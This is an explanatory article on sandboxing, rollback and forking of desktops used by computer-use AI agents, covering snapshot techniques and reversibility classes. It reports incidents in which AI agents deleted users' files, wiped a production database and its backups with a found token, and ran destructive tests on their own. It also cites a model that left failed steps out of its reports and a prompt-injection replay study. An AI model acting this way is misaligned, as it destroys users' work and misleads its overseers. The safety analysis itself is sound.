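# Rollback, forking and isolation of live desktops used by AI agents

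## What a computer-use agent can damage, and what rollback, forking and isolation mean

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse, keyboard and command line. It can fill in a form in an old program, rename two hundred files, or copy figures from a website into a spreadsheet. It can also make mistakes, on a machine that may hold the only copy of someone's work. Isolation, rollback and forking limit the damage such mistakes can do. Isolation keeps the agent's changes away from the user's own desktop. Rollback returns a desktop to an earlier state. Forking makes a second running copy of a desktop, so that the agent can work in the copy while the user carries on in the original.

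Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and update a report. The folder holds 4 gigabytes of scans, exports and old drafts. The report is open in a word processor and contains an unsaved paragraph. The new sales figures for it are on a company website, where the user's browser is already logged in. The user keeps rewriting the report's introduction while the agent works. This running desktop, with its files, open programs, program memory, windows and logged-in sessions, is a live workspace.

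### The agent loop

The model exchanges messages with an ordinary program, the harness, which does the clicking. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this exchange as a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with one or more actions, such as a left click at a pair of screen coordinates. The harness performs them in order and sends back the results, usually with a new screenshot, and the model replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no further actions or the harness reaches a preset limit. OpenAI's *Computer use* divides the same loop into five steps, and Microsoft summarizes it as screenshot, action, screenshot.

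Anthropic's toolset has 17 actions, mostly kinds of clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing. Claude typically also has a text editor and a command line, which add considerably to the damage it can do because one command can alter thousands of files without anything changing on the screen.

A turn is one model reply together with the actions it causes, often several, such as a click on a search box, some typing and a screenshot. The typing goes wherever the click left the cursor, so Anthropic tells developers to run the actions in sequence and skip the rest if one fails. A click that lands in the wrong place without failing is worse, because the agent could then type the search words into the middle of the report. The model could notice this in the next screenshot, but Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes a step worked without checking. A mistake in the fourth turn may not be discovered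 until the twentieth, or until after the agent has finished.

Several large companies released such agents to ordinary users within about ten weeks in autumn 2026. Meta released its Muse agent in the United States on 8 September, with most uses free, and OpenAI began rolling out its always-on Dots agents to subscribers on 29 September, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. On 1 October GitHub (2026) opened a public preview that lets its Copilot assistant operate desktop programs on macOS and Windows. Google released the Gemini app for Mac on 19 November. Friedman (2026), in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, presents it as a tool for errands much like the one in the example. Deutscher (2026), in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*, reports that it handles tasks that take dozens of actions and that it launched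 for paying subscribers in the United States.

### What a live workspace contains

Lost files are the obvious harm. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), a paper on forking running desktops, lists much more that a usable copy of a workspace has to include, from browser cookies to the clipboard. The state falls roughly into seven kinds.

| Kind of state | What it includes | What the agent could do to it in the example |
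|---|---|---|
| Files | Documents, folders, settings, installed programs | Delete the only signed scan as a duplicate |
| Process memory | Whatever running programs hold and have not written to disk | Close the word processor and lose the unsaved paragraph |
| Windows and clipboard | Open windows, cursor position, copied text | Copy a sales figure over text the user was about to paste |
| Browser profile | Tabs, cookies, history, browser settings | Log out of the company website |
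| Credentials | Passwords, and the keys and tokens that programs use to log in elsewhere | Upload a folder with a key in it |
| Local services | Background programs, such as a database or a file-syncing program | Stop the database that a spreadsheet reads from |
| Network connections | Live links to other computers | Cut off an upload halfway |

These kinds of state depend on one another. The report exists both on disk and in the word processor's memory, and the two versions differ. If someone restores only the file, the word processor still holds the version the agent spoiled, and the next save overwrites the restored file. In *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore treat files and memory as the minimum a snapshot must cover when an agent works with real software.

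Network connections are even harder to restore, because half of each one is on a remote server that doesn't roll back with the desktop. Xu and colleagues point out that the connection's sequence numbers and the login token may then no longer match what the server holds.

### Ambient authority

An agent that works in the user's account can do anything that account is allowed to do. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program's permissions come from where it runs, regardless of what the task needs. Tidying the folder and updating the report requires access to one folder, one document and one website, but the account also gives the agent access to the user's mail, tax returns and every other site where the browser is logged in.

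Huang and colleagues compared the access an unrestricted machine gives programs with the access used in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. The machine offered over 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls, which are requests to the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and hardware). People and an agent doing the same tasks used about a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files. File counts don't reflect what the files contain, and one exposed login key can matter more than a hundred thousand fonts and icons. But the gap is so wide that most such tasks could probably run with far less access.

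The excess matters most when the agent follows an attacker's instructions. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants them in material the model will read. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands on a webpage or in an image even when they conflict with the user's instructions. In the example, a line of text in one of the scans could redirect the agent, which would then act with all the user's permissions.

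Requiring permission for each application narrows this somewhat. Anthropic states that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications when it operates their desktop. Instead, Claude asks before it uses each one, and some sensitive kinds, such as trading platforms, are off limits by default. These permissions may not cover what other applications show on the screen, though. Tsai (2026), in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse*, quotes a press report about Jason Aten, a magazine editor who said he had not given Muse access to his messages. Muse asked him about one of his conversations anyway, and when he pressed it, replied that it had seen the notification previews. An assistant's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one is plausible, since an agent that can see the screen can read any notification that appears there.

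### Snapshot, fork and commit

A snapshot is a record of a workspace at one moment, which the system can later restore. Suppose the system takes one at 10:00, before the agent starts working directly on the user's desktop. At 10:20 the agent deletes the wrong scans. Rolling the desktop back to the 10:00 snapshot recovers the scans, but it also erases the twenty minutes of edits the user has made to the introduction.

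A fork avoids that collision. At 10:00 the system makes a second running copy of the workspace, called a branch, which then changes independently of the first. If the agent deletes the scans in its own branch, only that branch goes back to 10:00. Huang and colleagues define rollback this way, as returning one copy to an earlier version without affecting the others. Forking also permits parallel search, in which several attempts at a task start from the same state and the best one is kept. For example, an agent could sort the folder by date in one branch and by client in another.

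Committing a branch means making its changes part of the user's own workspace. The crudest way is to replace the user's workspace with the branch, but that would again delete the new introduction. A merge instead takes the tidied folder and the new sales figures from the branch and keeps the user's writing. If a branch went wrong, the system can discard it without committing anything.

Full copies would take up a lot of space, with three copies of the 4-gigabyte folder alone needing 12 gigabytes. Copy-on-write avoids most of this by letting every branch read the same stored data. When a branch changes a piece of that data, the system copies that piece and gives the branch its own version. Moving scans between subfolders changes the folder's listing but not the scans' contents, so the tidying takes up almost no extra space. The same method works for program memory.

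Branches usually run inside virtual machines or containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel. A container is a group of processes with a private view of files, processes and network. Containers are lighter than virtual machines because they share the host's kernel, but a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. According to Huang and colleagues, ordinary containers also often miss parts of a desktop, including its windows and browser profiles. A checkpoint tool, such as CRIU on Linux, only saves running processes and restarts them later.

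A system can provide either isolation or rollback without the other. A virtual machine with no snapshot confines the damage but cannot reverse it. With a snapshot of the user's own desktop, the user can restore the desktop to its earlier state, but the snapshot does not limit what the agent can damage.

Every rollback also has a recovery boundary, the set of state that it restores; everything outside stays as it is. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine, including its memory, would restore the unsaved paragraph, but a snapshot of files alone would not. Neither covers the company's website or a client's inbox. A consequence outside the machine, such as a sent email or a payment, is an external effect, and Huang and colleagues say that their system does not roll such effects back.

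### The user's PC, a separate PC or a cloud desktop

An agent running on the user's own computer has everything the task needs, including the open report and the logged-in browser, and it can damage all of it. Gemini's Mac app, Copilot's desktop control and the Mac version of Muse all run this way. Deutscher reports that Gemini works in a background window so that the user can keep working. That window is only a separate view, and the app still operates programs on the user's computer.

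A separate PC contains the damage better, but Huang and colleagues object that it is expensive, inconvenient and cut off from the user's real working state. In the example, the user would have to copy the folder across and log in to the company website again, and the unsaved paragraph would remain on the user's own PC. Someone would then have to copy the results back.

A cloud desktop has much the same gap, with the added drawback that the data moves to a provider's machine. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a dedicated secure computer with its own browser. Each Dot also has a cloud computer, and Anthropic runs the work of Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, in a temporary environment on its servers that cannot reach the user's network. These arrangements protect the user's laptop but do much less to protect the user's accounts. Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins,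 according to Riley, and a message sent from a cloud computer still reaches its recipient.

The products also mix these arrangements. With permission, a Dot can work directly on its owner's laptop, and Muse acts on local apps and data as well as in the cloud. Cowork's older local sessions, which Anthropic still supports for existing desktop deployments, run the code Claude writes in an isolated virtual machine. The agent loop, including reads and writes in folders the user has connected, runs directly on the device. An agent tidying a connected folder in such a session would therefore change the real files, despite the virtual machine.

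### Preventing a bad action and recovering from one

Most of the advice developers get is about preventing damage. Anthropic recommends four measures, none of which reverses damage already done: a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, no access to sensitive data, a short list of permitted websites, and human confirmation of consequential decisions.

OpenAI gives more detail on which actions need a person. The user should take over for the last step of a password change, and the agent should always ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a payment. For moving or renaming files, permission in the original request can be enough. That rule is sensible, but the example could still go wrong under it. Moving a file into a folder that already holds one of the same name can replace the existing file, and the standard Linux move command normally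 does so without asking. The user would then lose a document after approving some tidying, even though no step looked like a deletion.

Recovery deals with errors that get past such rules. Xu and colleagues compare three ways of returning to an earlier state. The system can replay every command from the beginning up to the chosen point, which takes longer the further the work has gone. It can reverse the actions one at a time, but many actions, such as file deletion, can't be reversed. Or it can restore a snapshot, which takes up storage but doesn't depend on undoing each step. They conclude that an agent that explores several courses of action needs at least some form of snapshot. Replay has a further weakness on a desktop in use, because the agent's list of commands doesn't include the user's own clicks or changes to websites.

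Rollback cannot undo external effects, so the system has to stop harmful ones before they happen. If the agent mails the report to the wrong client at 10:15, a rollback to 10:00 leaves the message in the client's inbox. It may also remove the local record that the message was sent, causing the agent to send a second one when it tries again. The system therefore has to either ask the user before sending the message or hold it as a staged effect until the user commits the branch.

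## Working out which damage can be undone

Most of the losses that users of AI agents reported in 2026 were deleted files. Recovery usually depended on having a copy somewhere the agent could not change.

### Reported losses

On 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The cause is unknown because Baude has not disclosed which Claude model he used or how it reached his files, as Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. The recovery worked because Dropbox keeps its version history on its own servers,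 so deleting a file on the user's computer doesn't remove the earlier versions.

In September, a developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, lost 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, by their own account. The only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The article adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. The suspected cause is a directory junction, a Windows folder entry that leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk. If a copied folder contains one, a command that empties the copy can follow it and empty the original as well.

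The deletion also erased the project's Git history. Git, the tool most programmers use to keep old versions of their work, normally stores those versions inside the project folder. A snapshot on another machine would have saved both the files and their history.

Sebastien Guillemot, another developer, lost 700 gigabytes of data in August, including a week's work, while trying to make agents' deletions safer. He had asked Claude for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and empty it afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the model started a second copy of itself to review the script, and Anthropic's software judged the script risky and switched to an older model. The older model then ran a safety test on the deletion command, and a clash between variables turned the test into a real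 deletion. The switch may have contributed, but that is the article's guess. If Guillemot had kept hourly snapshots that the agent couldn't access, he would have lost at most an hour's work.

In another August case, a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows system. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model decided it had put the backup in the wrong place, tried to delete it, and deleted the user's whole profile folder. This account also rests on one anonymous post. A snapshot would have helped only if something other than the agent had made it beforehand.

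The best-established case is one that OpenAI confirmed. In July, several people reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files while working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, acknowledged "a handful of reports" in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026). On macOS and Linux, a setting called HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point HOME at a temporary folder, then deleted the real personal folder by mistake. Matt Shumer, an AI investor, lost most of the files on his Mac this way, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a developer named Joey Kudish reported a similar deletion but had backups and recovered.

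Bruno Lemos lost a production database that his live service depended on. He says the model decided on its own to run destructive tests. Sottiaux's statement concerns deleted files, so it doesn't confirm Lemos's account. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) found that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox around the agent. That is a good argument for using a sandbox, though it would be stronger if anyone had published how many people used each mode.

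A snapshot of the user's own computer would not have helped in the last case. An agent running on Claude in Cursor, a code editor, was troubleshooting a test system at a company called PocketOS. According to Cross, who gives few details, it found an access token for the company's infrastructure and deleted both the live data and the backups. If that account is right, the backups were separate from the data but the same token could delete both, so only a backup that the token could not delete would have survived.

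In all these cases except Baude's, where the interface is unknown, the agent was running commands or code, and hardly any involved clicking through a desktop. Many users of coding agents know how to find the cause of a deletion and post about it, so the reports probably undercount less noticeable losses, such as a spreadsheet cell that an agent overwrote by clicking in the wrong place. OpenAI's 2025 *Operator System Card*, the safety document for an early agent that clicked on web pages, warned of mistakes that are "challenging to reverse" and described confirmation prompts before critical actions.

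### How often agents destroy data

A collection of incidents can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended well. The closest available measure comes from the tests AI companies run before a release. In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), testers put a user's changes and data in parts of the working environment where the agent is likely to overwrite them. One score measures only whether the agent left them alone, and the other also requires it to finish the task correctly.

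| Model | Left the user's data alone | Left it alone and finished correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest of the three 5.6 models) | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of test cases, Sol overwrote something in about 17 percent of them, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions but dropped them for GPT-5.6, which may explain part of the difference. Luna, the cheapest model, had the worst result, overwriting data in more than a quarter of cases. The testers designed these cases as traps, so the rates in ordinary use should be far lower.

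The same card also reports how reliably models ask the user for confirmation at the right moments while operating a computer. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes messages, but 0.93 for confirmations in general. If an agent had an independent 0.93 chance of handling each decision correctly, it would get ten in a row right slightly less than half the time. Real decisions are probably easier than the test's, but a long task contains many of them.

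OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra, released in September, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorized transactions in realistic browsing and office settings. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra was also flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Users can't tell from that comparison how many deletions to expect.

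The models released in November seem to have brought no further improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the agent tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to the user. A user who isn't told that a step failed won't think to roll it back. Mowshowitz also doubts the scores, because GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing when it is being tested.

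An agent may well be careful on average, but no published figure gives the chance that it will destroy something while tidying a particular folder. It is easier to work out in advance what could be recovered if it did.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to undo them, and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each.

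| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Go ahead |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Go ahead, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
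| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or make up for it | Never act alone |

R2 involves compensation, a further action that offsets an effect, such as a refund. R3 also covers changes to passwords, permissions and service availability. An agent can still perform an R4 action if a person explicitly authorizes it.

Exact restoration, the standard for R1, has three conditions. Something must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or program doing the recovery must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Baude's deletion probably met all three, since Dropbox had the old versions, Baude could restore them, and nobody else was relying on the folder that afternoon. The loss of the other developer's 48,218 files would have failed the first condition as soon as the Git history disappeared,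 unless another copy existed.

The second condition is compatible with keeping snapshots out of the agent's reach, as long as the user or the harness can restore them. The agent can be allowed to ask for a restore without being able to alter or delete the snapshot.

Waghmare and Sufi classify each call together with its arguments, because the same command can delete a temporary file or a personal folder. A call with several effects gets the class of the worst one. A call that the system doesn't recognize counts as R4, which is a sensible default for the command line.

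Saving the earlier state can lower an action's class to R1, but only if the system confirms the save before the agent acts. If the save fails, the action keeps its original class. Saving a copy never lowers the class of a disclosure, because the recipient still has the information after the state is restored.

The classes measure how reversible damage is, regardless of its severity. Deleting a worthless draft is R4 if no copy exists. An R2 payment might leave the user's account empty for two weeks until the refund arrives.

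### Ten desktop actions

The next table applies these definitions to the desktop from the first section, where an agent tidies a folder of scans and updates a report. The ratings are illustrative and assume that the user does the recovery and that there is no snapshot unless the table mentions one.

| Action | Usual class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sales figures on the company website | R0 | R4 if the agent opens an outside web address with private data written into it |
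| Move a scan to a subfolder | R1, if a log records the old location | R4 if the scan replaces the only copy of another file with the same name |
| Move a meeting in a shared calendar | R1, if the notices to colleagues count as incidental | Higher if a colleague has already rearranged a trip around the new time |
| Install a program | R2, because uninstalling it may leave some settings behind | R1 with a snapshot of the whole disk |
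| Buy a train ticket that is refundable for a fixed fee | R2 | R4 if the ticket is non-refundable |
| Change the password for the company website | R3 | A desktop snapshot doesn't help, because it brings back a saved password that the site no longer accepts |
| Delete the only signed scan | R4 | R1 with a snapshot the user can restore, R3 if only an administrator can restore it |
| Save a new version over the report | R4 | R1 if the word processor keeps old versions |
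| Close the word processor with a paragraph unsaved | R4 | R1 with an automatic recovery copy or a snapshot that includes program memory |
| Email the report to a client | R4 | R1 if the agent only saves a private draft |

A complete snapshot, including program memory, would bring the installation, the deletion, the overwritten report and the lost paragraph down to R1. It would not help with the ticket, the password or the email, so those still need the user's approval or have to be staged.

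The location of a file matters too. If the scans are in a folder the user shares with a client, the client may notice that one is missing and send another before anyone restores it, and then the third condition fails. Even a small action can be hard to classify. Waghmare and Sufi's list of tools rates closing a browser tab with a half-written message in it as R3, but in their tests, whether the text came back depended on the browser and the type of text box.

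The calendar entry's classification depends on a debatable rule. Waghmare and Sufi class a deliberate message to outsiders as R4 but ignore notifications that only accompany another change. Someone who counts every notification as a disclosure would put the moved meeting in R4.

### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Of these, 333 only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are in R4 and only 31 are in R1. These counts don't measure how often agents use each tool.

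The protocol already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The researchers could compare these marks with their own labels for 481 tools, and the two led to different classes for 118 of them. No mark exists for compensation, so every R2 tool in the comparison was classed differently. In 20 cases, using the marks would have allowed an action without approval when the labels required it, and in 41 cases it would have required approval when the labels did not.

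The labels are drafts, though, which the researchers wrote with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and gave 148 a class. Only 75 of those classes matched the draft label, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of R1, but the review put only two of the sampled tools in that class. The disagreements were partly about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it, which are the conditions that define R1. Users therefore have reason to test a "restorable" label on their own setup before relying on it.

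The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to find where different approval rules would have stopped the agent. The runs came from two benchmarks, one of which tests agents against prompt injection. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could tie it to a specific action in 29 of them.

| Approval rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
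|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard builds on the reversibility classes by tracking what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because the address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. All 11 of the extra attack actions depended on treating web pages this way, and the result fell back to 18 when the researchers counted them as ordinary reading.

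Stopping 11 more attacks is worth nine extra requests, but both rules interrupt people very often. In harmless runs, the guard would have asked about more than a fifth of the agent's calls. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Users who see that many requests may start approving them without reading them. The replay can't measure this because it only marks where a pause would have come and doesn't rerun the agent. All the runs also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the attacks that succeeded may differ from those that would work on a current agent.

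Saving the earlier state can avoid an approval request by making an action R1, but in the replay it reduced the total only from 1,904 requests to 1,903. The runs contained 59 additions to files, of which 15 met the conditions for a private saved copy, and only one of those 15 was in a harmless run. An agent that mostly moves, renames and deletes a user's own files should benefit much more, because a reliable snapshot would turn most of those actions into R1.

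## Taking a snapshot of a running desktop

A snapshot can restore the deleted scans and the unsaved paragraph only if it records the desktop's files and program memory at the same moment. Both change constantly. While the agent moves a scan, the word processor may be writing a recovery copy and the browser may be updating its history. The usual solution is to briefly pause every program, record the files and memory, and let the programs continue.

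### Freeze, save and resume

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze every process in the workspace. (A process is a running program or a part of one; a browser often has dozens.)
2. Record the process tree, meaning which process started which, along with each one's threads and open files.
3. Save the memory of each process.
4. Snapshot the files.
5. Resume the processes.

Nothing runs between the first step and the last, so the saved memory and files show the desktop at the same instant, even though the system records them one after the other. If the freeze interrupts a program halfway through writing a file, the restored program finishes the write, as long as the snapshot includes both the file and the program's memory. A snapshot of the files alone would leave the file half written, as a power cut would.

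*DejaView* (Laadan, Baratto and colleagues, 2007) described a Linux desktop that worked this way. It recorded everything the user saw and took a snapshot of the running session up to once a second. The user could choose an earlier moment and press "Take me back", which revived the session from the last snapshot before that moment and opened it in a new window beside the current session.

Users would notice a freeze every second unless it was very short, so DejaView did most of the slow work before or after it. Before the freeze, it wrote pending file changes to disk and waited for any process in the middle of a disk operation, since such a process can't stop immediately. During the freeze, it marked memory copy-on-write instead of copying it, and saved only the parts that had changed since the last snapshot. It wrote the result to disk after the programs resumed.

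In application benchmarks, programs stopped for less than 10 milliseconds per snapshot. In 16 hours of ordinary use by graduate students, who often had several applications open, the average pause was about 20 milliseconds. Laadan and colleagues put the threshold for a noticeable delay at 150 milliseconds. The recordings grew by 2.5 megabytes a second in ordinary use. Compression reduced this to 0.6 megabytes a second, or about 2 gigabytes an hour. Reviving a session took several seconds from disk, and about half a second if the data was still in memory.

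Programs use far more memory now than in 2007, so a current desktop may not match these figures, but the principle of keeping slow work out of the freeze still holds. TClone, the desktop-forking system from the first section, copies no memory contents while the programs are stopped, so according to Huang and colleagues the length of the freeze doesn't depend on how much memory or disk space the workspace uses.

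### How CRIU saves and restores processes

DejaView needed its own kernel modules. CRIU checkpoints and restores processes using facilities that Linux already has, and most of the newer systems build on it. The *Checkpoint/Restore* page of CRIU's documentation describes the method.

CRIU starts from one process and works through its children and their threads, stopping each with the interface that debuggers use. It then reads the information the kernel provides about each process, such as its open files and memory layout.

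The memory's contents are harder to get because CRIU has to read them from inside the process. It first inserts a few bytes of code that make the frozen process reserve extra memory, then copies a larger helper routine into that space and runs it. The helper passes the process's memory to CRIU in pages (small fixed-size blocks), and CRIU writes them to image files. CRIU then removes the helper, puts the original code back and releases the process.

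The kernel can mark the memory pages a program has written to since the last save, so that later saves need to include only those pages. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for rolling back agents' work, makes this possible after a rollback too by using the restored snapshot as the new baseline. Without a baseline, the next save would have to include everything again.

To restore a snapshot, CRIU turns itself into the saved programs. It first works out which processes shared which resources, then creates a new process for each saved one. Next it reopens their files, recreates their connections and loads most of their memory.

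CRIU then has to remove its own code from each process to make room for the program's. It does this with a small block of code in memory that neither CRIU nor the program uses. It restores timers, permissions and threads last. Some timers might go off early if restored sooner, and CRIU needs its own administrator permissions until the end.

CRIU records which files a program has open, but generally not their contents, and it reopens them by name. A separate tool therefore has to snapshot the files while the programs are frozen and restore them before the programs resume.

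### Snapshotting the files

Copying the 4-gigabyte folder during the freeze would stop the desktop for seconds at least. Two kinds of filesystem avoid the copy.

OverlayFS, which is part of Linux and widely used for containers, stacks directories in layers. According to the Linux kernel documentation, if a file exists in both the upper and the lower layer, programs see the upper version. Normally only the upper layer is writable, so when a program changes a file in the lower layer, OverlayFS first copies the file to the upper layer. To take a snapshot, the system makes the current upper layer read-only and puts an empty one on top. To roll back, it removes the layers added since the snapshot and puts a new empty one on top.

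This is simple, but ordinary OverlayFS copies the whole file even for a tiny edit. Correcting the title stored in a 300-megabyte scan would take up another 300 megabytes. Reading also gets slower as layers are added. In a test by Huang and colleagues on a 1-megabyte file, reading unchanged data took about 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers and 5.7 with 50. OverlayFS also sets its layers when the system mounts the filesystem (attaches it for use). Changing them requires unmounting the filesystem, which can't be done while programs have files open on it.

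Filesystems such as btrfs and ZFS apply copy-on-write to small blocks instead of whole files, and leave the old blocks in place. A snapshot only has to keep the old index, which lists the blocks that made up each file, so it takes almost the same time for a large folder as for a small one.

*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agents' environments, reports that ZFS snapshots took 12 to 22 milliseconds in tests that included modifying 100 megabytes of data and creating a thousand small files. Saving process memory was much slower, with CRIU taking 1.3 seconds to save 16 sets of 128 megabytes at once. That load is more like a server running many agents than one person's desktop, but saving memory is usually the slowest part on a desktop too.

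A Btrfs snapshot can also miss files without reporting an error. Btrfs divides a disk into subvolumes, which look like folders but have separate snapshots. According to the Btrfs documentation, a snapshot of one subvolume leaves out any others nested inside it. If the user's home folder is a nested subvolume, a snapshot of the main system would contain the word processor but not the report.

### Why files and memory must match

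*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents another system for rolling back agents, describes what goes wrong when someone restores only the files or only the memory.

If the system rolls back only the files, running programs still hold newer data. In the first section's example, a word processor saves its spoiled version over the restored report. A database can fail less visibly. Suppose the database behind the user's spreadsheet keeps recently used records in memory. If the system rolls back the database's files while the database is running, the database may later write some of its newer records into the older files. The files then contain a mixture of old and new data that never existed at any one moment, and the database may not be able to read them.

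If a rollback restores only memory, that memory no longer matches the files, which have changed since the snapshot. Laadan and colleagues give the example of a program that was using a temporary file at the time of the snapshot. If that file is later deleted, restoring the program's memory isn't enough to get the program running again.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which nothing crashes. An agent writes "a" to a file and adds "b" in a later turn. The system then restores the agent's program to its state before that later turn but leaves the newer file in place. The program has no record of adding the "b", so it adds the letter again, and the file contains "abb" instead of "ab". On the user's desktop, the same error could put October's sales into the report twice.

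Crab allows this mismatch for one process, the agent's own program, because saving its memory after every turn would add a lot of overhead. After a restore, Crab replays to the program the model replies it had already received, without rerunning the commands, until the program's state matches the files.

Crab and DeltaBox treat a snapshot as a matching pair of files and memory. They make it available for rollback only when both parts are ready, so a crash halfway through can't leave an incomplete snapshot that looks usable. When DeltaBox rolls back, it lets the program continue only after the matching files are in place.

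As in the previous section, the save must succeed before the agent acts. Crab saves the workspace while the model generates its next reply. If the reply arrives first, Crab holds it until the snapshot is complete.

### Putting the display server inside the snapshot

On Linux, a display server manages the screen for programs and keeps part of their state, including their windows and often the clipboard. If a word processor is inside the captured environment and the display server is outside it, the snapshot contains the document's text but not the window that shows it.

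CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* states that CRIU can't save a graphical program connected to a laptop's normal display server. The obstacle is the data the display server holds for the program, not the connection, which is an ordinary link between two programs. CRIU's *X applications* explains that CRIU would have to retrieve all of that data from the display server, then send it back on restore so that the windows reappeared. That would take detailed knowledge of the display server's protocol, which CRIU doesn't have.

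The way around this is to run a second display server inside the workspace and freeze it with everything else. CRIU's *VNC* demonstrates this with a display server that draws the desktop in memory and sends the picture to a separate viewer. One command saves the display server, the window manager and the application together. The viewer stays outside the workspace, and its picture stops moving during the freeze.

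DejaView ran its display server inside the captured session. TClone puts one in every container and shows the user the desktop over an encrypted web connection. Each copy of the workspace therefore has its own windows, cursor and clipboard, so the agent can't overwrite something the user has just copied.

The whole desktop has to be running in a suitable container or virtual machine before the user starts work. If a report is already open on an ordinary Linux desktop, CRIU can't capture the word processor together with its window.

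### Saving a whole virtual machine

A running desktop is easier to snapshot in a virtual machine because the display server and kernel are already inside the machine. QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, includes the processor state, memory, virtual devices and all writable disks in its snapshots, according to its documentation. This captures background services, file locks and connections between programs in the machine, so nobody has to list the processes or work out which of them share resources. The method works for Windows as well as Linux.

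*OS-Wizard* (2026), a project that trains computer-use agents on specialist software, such as a molecule viewer and a mapping program, explains the procedure in detail. To save, the controller pauses the virtual machine and writes its memory, processor state and device state to a file. It then shuts the machine down, keeps the disk image unchanged from then on, and creates an empty layer on top for later changes before restarting the machine from the saved file. To go back, it discards the current layer, puts a new one over the saved disk image and loads the matching memory file.

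The rule about matching files and memory applies here too, since pairing a disk image with the wrong memory file would cause the same errors on a larger scale. A full snapshot also stores memory unrelated to the task, and the machines in *OS-Wizard* have 8 gigabytes of memory each.

Even so, the project could not reliably restore the machine's virtual graphics card. The developers switched the card off and used a display server that draws into ordinary memory, so the snapshot saves the screen image along with the rest of memory.

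### What resists capture

Graphics cards cause the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they have their own memory, which CRIU doesn't read. CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing* describes add-ons from the card makers that save this memory. NVIDIA's add-on is for CUDA, a system for running calculations on the card, such as those in AI models, and doesn't cover drawing windows. *Proposal to add CRIU support to DRM render nodes*, an older message to the Linux kernel developers about AMD cards, said that fully supporting graphical applications would require saving more state than supporting calculations does.

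For now, the dependable choice is to render the desktop on the CPU, which is good enough for documents and web pages but would be slow for video editing or 3D design.

Other hardware is harder still, because CRIU has no general way to read the state inside a physical device and so can't save a program that has one open. In the example, a scanning program connected to the scanner could by itself make the whole snapshot fail. This error is at least visible, so the harness can keep the agent from starting.

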